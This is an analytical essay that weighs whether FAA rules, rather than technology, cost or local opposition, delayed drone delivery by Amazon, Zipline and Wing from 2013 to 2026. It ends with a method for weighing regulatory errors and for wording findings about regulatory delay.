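Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, unveiled the company's delivery drone on American television in December 2013 and estimated that the service was at least four or five years away, as Bishop (2026) recalls in *Amazon finally set to deliver on its 13-year-old drone promise*. Amazon said on its website that it hoped the FAA would have rules in place as early as 2015, and it promised to be ready by then. The difference between the two timelines was a reason to doubt that only the rules were missing.

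Congress first told the FAA to bring drones into the national airspace in 2012, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. In 2013 a firm still needed special permission for any commercial flight, including outdoor tests. In July 2014 Amazon asked for permission to test. The FAA gave it in March 2015, for a design Amazon had already abandoned. That month Paul Misener, an Amazon vice president, told a Senate subcommittee that no other country had made the company wait more than a month or two. The FAA approved tests of newer drones in April.

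Misener's complaint was good by the standards of this field, because he named the agency, the permission and the length of the wait, and the dates support his account. But Amazon was testing abroad in the meantime, so it lost less than nine months of development. And if Bezos's forecast was right, Amazon had no finished service for the FAA to delay in 2015.

The FAA also had some reason for caution. The transportation department's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2016) reported that drone sightings, mostly by pilots, had risen to more than 100 a month, and that FAA field offices often didn't know where or when operators would be flying. These findings show that the FAA was poorly prepared to supervise a large commercial fleet, though not that delivery drones were dangerous, since many of the drones sighted may have belonged to hobbyists. In this period, the rules were the main limit on Amazon's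 American tests, while its deliveries were limited mainly by the technology.

### Mid-2016 to 2019: Britain, Rwanda and the first American pilots

In June 2016 the FAA published a general rule for small commercial drones. *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018), another audit by the inspector general, reports that the rule excluded flights beyond the operator's line of sight unless the FAA granted a waiver, and that the industry valued such flights highly. A delivery firm can hardly do without them, because an operator loses sight of a small drone long before it reaches most customers.

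Britain moved sooner. In July 2016 its Civil Aviation Authority agreed to let Amazon test flights beyond the operator's sight, obstacle-avoiding sensors, and one person operating several drones. That December Amazon made its first drone delivery to a customer, near Cambridge. *Wired* reported in 2021 that Amazon had cut more than 100 jobs in its British drone operation, and the company did not open a service to British customers until 2026, in Darlington.

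If American rules had been the only obstacle, Amazon would probably have launched in Britain within a few years. It didn't, which counts against the complaint. But the British permission covered only trials, and Amazon could not be sure of getting permission for a commercial service, so a likelihood ratio of about one half seems fairer than one tenth.

The evidence from Rwanda supports the opposite conclusion. In October 2016 the American firm Zipline began flying blood to Rwandan hospitals, far beyond its operators' sight, in drones that looked like small aeroplanes and dropped their packages by parachute. Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues studied 12,733 of these orders and reported in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2022 that the average delivery took about 50 minutes, at least 79 minutes less than the estimated time by road, and that hospitals threw away far less expired blood.

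Zipline had a working product in 2016 but began regular American deliveries only in 2020, in North Carolina, under an FAA waiver. The FAA's rules are a likely cause of much of that gap, but differences between the two countries may also have contributed. In Rwanda, the government paid for the service, the roads were slow and the skies were quiet, while an American hospital near a motorway had less need of a drone. Zipline's success also does not show that Amazon was ready, because dropping blood into a hospital's grounds is easier than placing a parcel in a garden with trees and a dog.

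Wing, a sister company of Google, gives a closer comparison because it delivered household goods in both Australia and the United States. It opened its Canberra service in April 2019 and its service in Christiansburg, Virginia, that October. If the Virginia service would otherwise have opened at the same time as Canberra's, American rules can explain a delay of about six months at most.

The FAA's first pilot programme, the Integration Pilot Program (IPP), ran from 2017 to 2020 and paired state, local and tribal governments with drone firms. The inspector general found that it had made progress but had not fully met the expectations of the industry and the participants, according to HSToday. The FAA accepted only a small share of applicants, so one would expect them to do better than the industry as a whole. The programme's shortfall is therefore evidence that something besides the rules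 was limiting firms, but only modest evidence, because participants still had to get individual permission for difficult flights.

Whether regulation held back drone delivery in these years depends on the firm. The waiver requirement probably held back Zipline and may have held back Wing for a few months. Amazon's main obstacle was still its own drone.

### 2020 to 2024: more permissions, few deliveries

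The FAA followed the IPP with a programme called BEYOND, which concentrated on flights beyond the operator's sight. By the end of its first phase, the programme had recorded 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them beyond sight, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. Over about four years and eight lead participants, that averages only around four flights beyond sight per participant per day.

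DRONELIFE (2025) reported that the participants met one of the programme's six targets for such flights. One target was to complete eight flights in a month without a visual observer (a person on the ground who watches for other aircraft) and then to increase the number. Three of the eight participants partly met it, and only one reached operations without observers that it could expand.

A rule requiring observers can look like a cost problem. Suppose a permit requires three observers on a delivery route, each paid $25 an hour, and the drone makes five deliveries an hour. The observers then cost $15 per delivery, which is more than most customers would pay for the whole service. A manager might truthfully say that drone delivery was too expensive, even though the expense came from the permit.

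FAA approvals for drone flights beyond the operator's sight rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, according to Unmanned Airspace, so the agency was not simply refusing permission. That total evidently includes several kinds of approval, because *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, counts only a little over 1,000 waivers for such flights up to December 2025. An investigator should check which figure a lobbyist or an official is quoting. The inspector general also blamed the results of BEYOND on turnover among the FAA's own programme managers and on a lack of variety among the participants and their missions.

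To get a waiver, an operator must explain how its drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. Most approved operators rely on receivers for ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their GPS position. But gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters may fly low without broadcasting. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can find some of them, but extra equipment adds weight, and microphones work best in quiet, remote places. Drones generally may not broadcast over ADS-B, because large numbers of them could saturate the frequencies. The FAA has concluded that existing technology is too limited and that the industry needs a new system that lets drones and other aircraft communicate with each other.

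Many firms could meet this evidence requirement only in part, so both the rule and the limits of their technology held them back. The requirement seems reasonable, since a drone that can't detect a crop duster might hit one. The criticism of the FAA is that it was slow to set out what a new system should do. GAO found that the agency had not defined who should do what, or by when, and the transportation department agreed to fix this.

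Amazon began drone deliveries in Lockeford, California, and College Station, Texas, in December 2022. By May 2023 it had made about 100, against a target of 10,000 for the year. Amazon had a real regulatory complaint, because the FAA restricted its drones from flying over people and roads until the company had shown that they were reliable. But its drones had crashed five times in four months at its Oregon test site in 2021 and 2022, so the FAA had a good reason to require that evidence.

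Walmart and its partners, which had the same regulator as Amazon, made about 6,000 drone deliveries in 2022. The comparison is rough because Walmart's partners flew different drones under different permissions, and some kept them within sight of a person. Still, a 60-to-1 difference in deliveries suggests that Amazon itself caused much of its trouble.

The FAA approved Amazon's newer drone, the MK30, in October 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating Amazon after drone cuts internet cable*. That September, operators accidentally launched two test flights at once and the drones collided (DroneXL, 2025). In December, two MK30s crashed in testing because their lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, misread rain as the ground and the drones shut off their propellers more than 200 feet up. A software update had made the sensor more sensitive to rain, according to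 DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025). Amazon suspended all its American drone deliveries from January to April 2025 while it fixed the software and the FAA approved the fix. The September collision is weak evidence about the drone because people caused it, but the December crashes are strong evidence because rain is common and the fault was in software Amazon was about to use for customer deliveries.

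### 2025 and 2026: growth before the new rule

Amazon's drone service then grew quickly. Greenawalt (2026), writing for the company in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*, reports that by August 2026 it was making thousands of deliveries a day from 11 American sites, each covering about 175 square miles. It had made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since January and planned to reach nearly 500 towns by the end of the year, six times as many as it then served.

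It did this without a standing rule for flights beyond sight, because the FAA's proposal, known as Part 108, was still under White House review in early December. Congress had required the FAA to propose the rule by September 2024, and the agency was about 11 months late. The law then gave it 16 months to finish, until 7 December 2026, as Ryan explains. If it had proposed the rule on time, the 16 months would have ended in January 2026. The White House had held the draft since 10 July, well beyond the usual 90 days for such reviews, though officials may extend them. These delays are attributable to regulators under any method of counting.

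However, they did not keep Amazon from expanding. It went from a few sites to 11 on individual approvals, so it did not need Part 108 to open for business. The missing rule may have made its growth slower or more expensive, and Amazon may have opened some sites early because it expected the rule. Smaller firms have a stronger complaint because they must spread the cost of each application over fewer flights. In November 2026 the FAA was still giving permission one firm and one route at a time. Comoglio (2026) reports in *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform* that the agency authorised the drone company Skyways to fly a drone beyond its operator's sight from a Shell site in Louisiana to a platform in the Gulf.

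The main dispute over Part 108 stems from the difficulty of detecting other aircraft. Today a small drone must give way to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones, except near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. If drones could reliably detect every aircraft, the FAA would have less need to change who gives way. The rule would therefore remove a legal obstacle partly by shifting the burden of a technical problem to other pilots. Even a finished rule will leave work to do on flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, which BEYOND's second phase will examine (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*).

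Amazon's accidents show that its drones are still bad at avoiding obstacles. In October 2025 two of them hit the boom of the same crane in Arizona (Shepardson 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*). In November 2025 one cut an internet cable in Texas. In July 2026 one came down in a garden in Darlington after hitting an object, according to Amazon, which says the aircraft itself was working. On 20 November 2026 one hit power lines near Detroit (Betz 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*) and landed on a garage roof, injuring nobody on the ground (Carmody 2026, *Drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop; federal regulators gathering information*).

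In all four cases, which occurred within 14 months, a drone struck an obstacle in its path. This pattern suggests that the drones have trouble detecting cranes and wires, a limit that no change in the rules would remove, although four accidents among hundreds of thousands of deliveries may be a low rate and other crashes may have had different causes. Regulators also did not keep Amazon grounded for long. It resumed flights in Arizona two days after the crane collisions.

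Cost is a further obstacle, and it matters more as the service grows. Amazon projected that a drone delivery would cost about $63, according to DroneXL (2025), which was repeating an earlier analysis. In 2026 Amazon charged customers without a Prime subscription $4.99. If both figures held, it would lose about $58 on each delivery. At its 2026 target of a million deliveries, it would lose $58 million, which it can easily afford, but at its 2030 goal of 500 million deliveries a year, it would lose $29 billion a year. The cost per delivery should fall with volume and may already have fallen, but unless it falls a great deal, it will keep Amazon well short of its 2030 goal whatever the FAA decides.

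Some communities also object to the drones. FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that College Station residents compared the noise to saws, leaf blowers and a hive of bees, and that the mayor urged the FAA to reject a large expansion. Amazon now flies its drones elsewhere in Texas.

In Britain a rule probably is limiting Amazon. The Darlington site may fly only on weekdays, in daylight and fair weather, with at most 10 flights an hour and 100 deliveries a day, according to *Amazon's drone fleet is expanding sixfold in America* (Popa, 2026). If "thousands of deliveries" a day in America means at least 2,000, the average American site makes at least about 180, so a British site with similar demand would reach its cap. Amazon could settle the matter by publishing its daily deliveries in Darlington. A figure near 100 would mean the complaint is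 sound, while one near 20 would mean the cap isn't limiting Amazon. The permission expires on 31 December, and investigators are still looking into the July crash, so the regulator will soon have to decide whether to raise the cap, keep it or let the permission lapse.

In these two years, technology and cost limited Amazon's American service more than the missing rule did. There is too little evidence to say which mattered more for smaller American operators. In Britain, the cap probably did limit service.

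### What each mistake costs

A binding rule may still be worth keeping. A legislator can err by loosening a rule that was preventing injuries, or by keeping one that delays a life-saving product. The harm from loosening is usually easier to see, because a crash has a known date and victim, while few people notice the deaths that a safer product would have prevented had it arrived sooner.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to count the second kind of death for automated cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They simulated 500 possible futures under several policies. One allowed the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long run, the 10% policy almost always saved more lives, and in some futures it saved more than half a million over about 30 years.

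The result assumes that automated cars replace trips people would otherwise drive, improve faster once many of them are on the road, and are 10% safer when they arrive. A regulator can't observe that last figure directly. A fleet with exactly 10% fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive roughly 22 billion miles before a regulator could statistically rule out that it was no safer. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would take about a century to drive that far. A 10% fall in injury crashes would be detectable after about 64 million miles, which Waymo passed long ago.

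Critics can also object that an average driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk and reckless drivers. The people at risk may not be the people who benefit, as when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian. An early crash can also set the technology back for years. Cruise took its whole driverless fleet off the road after an accident in San Francisco in 2023.

Lobbyists tend to quote estimates of lives saved without the condition attached to them. R Street Institute's *Biden's Skeptics Will Halt the Next Transportation Revolution*, a column by an American think tank that favours free markets, cites RAND's "hundreds of thousands of lives" and then criticises federal officials for investigating crashes of automated cars. But RAND's figure applies only to cars that are already safer than human drivers, and crash investigations are one way to find out whether automated cars meet that condition.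 The column makes a stronger argument when it says that agencies fear a conspicuous mistake more than the deaths caused by delay.

A short calculation can keep both mistakes in view. Suppose that a rule delays a product by a year. If the product is safe, an earlier launch would save 100 lives in that year. If it is not, the launch would cost 300 lives before the regulator could withdraw it. Let s be the probability that the product is safe. Loosening the rule saves lives on average if

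100s > 300(1 − s),

which means that s must exceed 75%. The figures are invented, but the structure is general: the worse the possible harm and the slower the regulator can reverse it, the more evidence of safety the firm should have to produce. The probability s is also a different number from the probability that the rule is binding. A complaint can be 95% likely to be right about the delay while the product has only an even chance of being safe.

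For drones, both kinds of harm depend on the cargo and the scale. A year's delay to a blood service for remote hospitals could lead to deaths, although the Rwandan study measured delivery times and wasted blood, not deaths. A year's delay to Amazon's service mostly means people wait longer for batteries and cosmetics. The FAA could reasonably give medical deliveries a faster route to approval under the same safety standard.

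Small fleets provide little evidence about rare accidents. Suppose that Amazon had made 300,000 deliveries without seriously injuring anyone. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one serious injury per 100,000 deliveries, or up to 5,000 a year at 500 million deliveries annually. A regulator can limit the harm from a mistaken approval by raising a cap in steps, so Britain's cap of 100 deliveries a day may be a sensible start even though it holds deliveries down. The cap is harder to defend if the regulator has no plan to raise it.

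### How to word the finding

A usable finding includes the specific rule, a range for the delay and the investigator's level of confidence. "Regulation held back drone delivery" includes none of these. The table lists wordings that the drone record can support. The percentages are judgments, which readers can change if they disagree.

| Firm and period | Rule | Delay due to the rule | Chance that the rule delayed deliveries by six months or more |
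|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in the US, 2013 to mid-2016 | Special permission for outdoor tests | Less than nine months of testing | 15% |
| Zipline in the US, 2016 to 2020 | Waiver to fly beyond sight | Up to three and a half years | 75% |
| Amazon in the US, 2022 to 2024 | Limits on flying over people and roads | Slower growth for up to 22 months, less if the MK30 was not ready sooner | 50% |
| Amazon in the US, 2025 to 2026 | No standing rule for flights beyond sight | Little visible effect on expansion | 20% |

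The evaluator should also state what evidence would change each finding. For Zipline, a 2017 letter from an American hospital offering a contract would raise the estimate, and evidence that no hospital wanted the service would lower it. For Amazon between 2022 and 2024, the dates when it submitted its reliability data would show how much of the wait was due to the FAA.

To test the industry's case, a legislator should next ask the FAA how many applications to fly beyond sight it receives, how long each spends with the agency and with the applicant, and how many firms withdraw. A year after Part 108 becomes final, the legislator should ask for the same figures again. If the old system was the main obstacle, small operators should enter the market and flights should rise faster than they already were. The proposed rule would let a delivery firm fly up to 100 drones under a simple permit, so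 the number of firms near that limit will show whether it is too low.

Journalists can do most of their checking before they publish a complaint. They should ask when the firm applied, what the agency last asked for and whether the firm runs the service anywhere else, and print the answers beside the complaint. If the firm refuses to answer, they should report that too.

Investors need to know what would happen to the firm's revenue if the rule changed tomorrow. For a drone company, they should ask for the cost per delivery, the number of deliveries per site per day and the share of flights that still need an observer. A firm that loses $58 on each delivery would lose money faster if a new rule let it make more deliveries, unless the rule also cut its costs.
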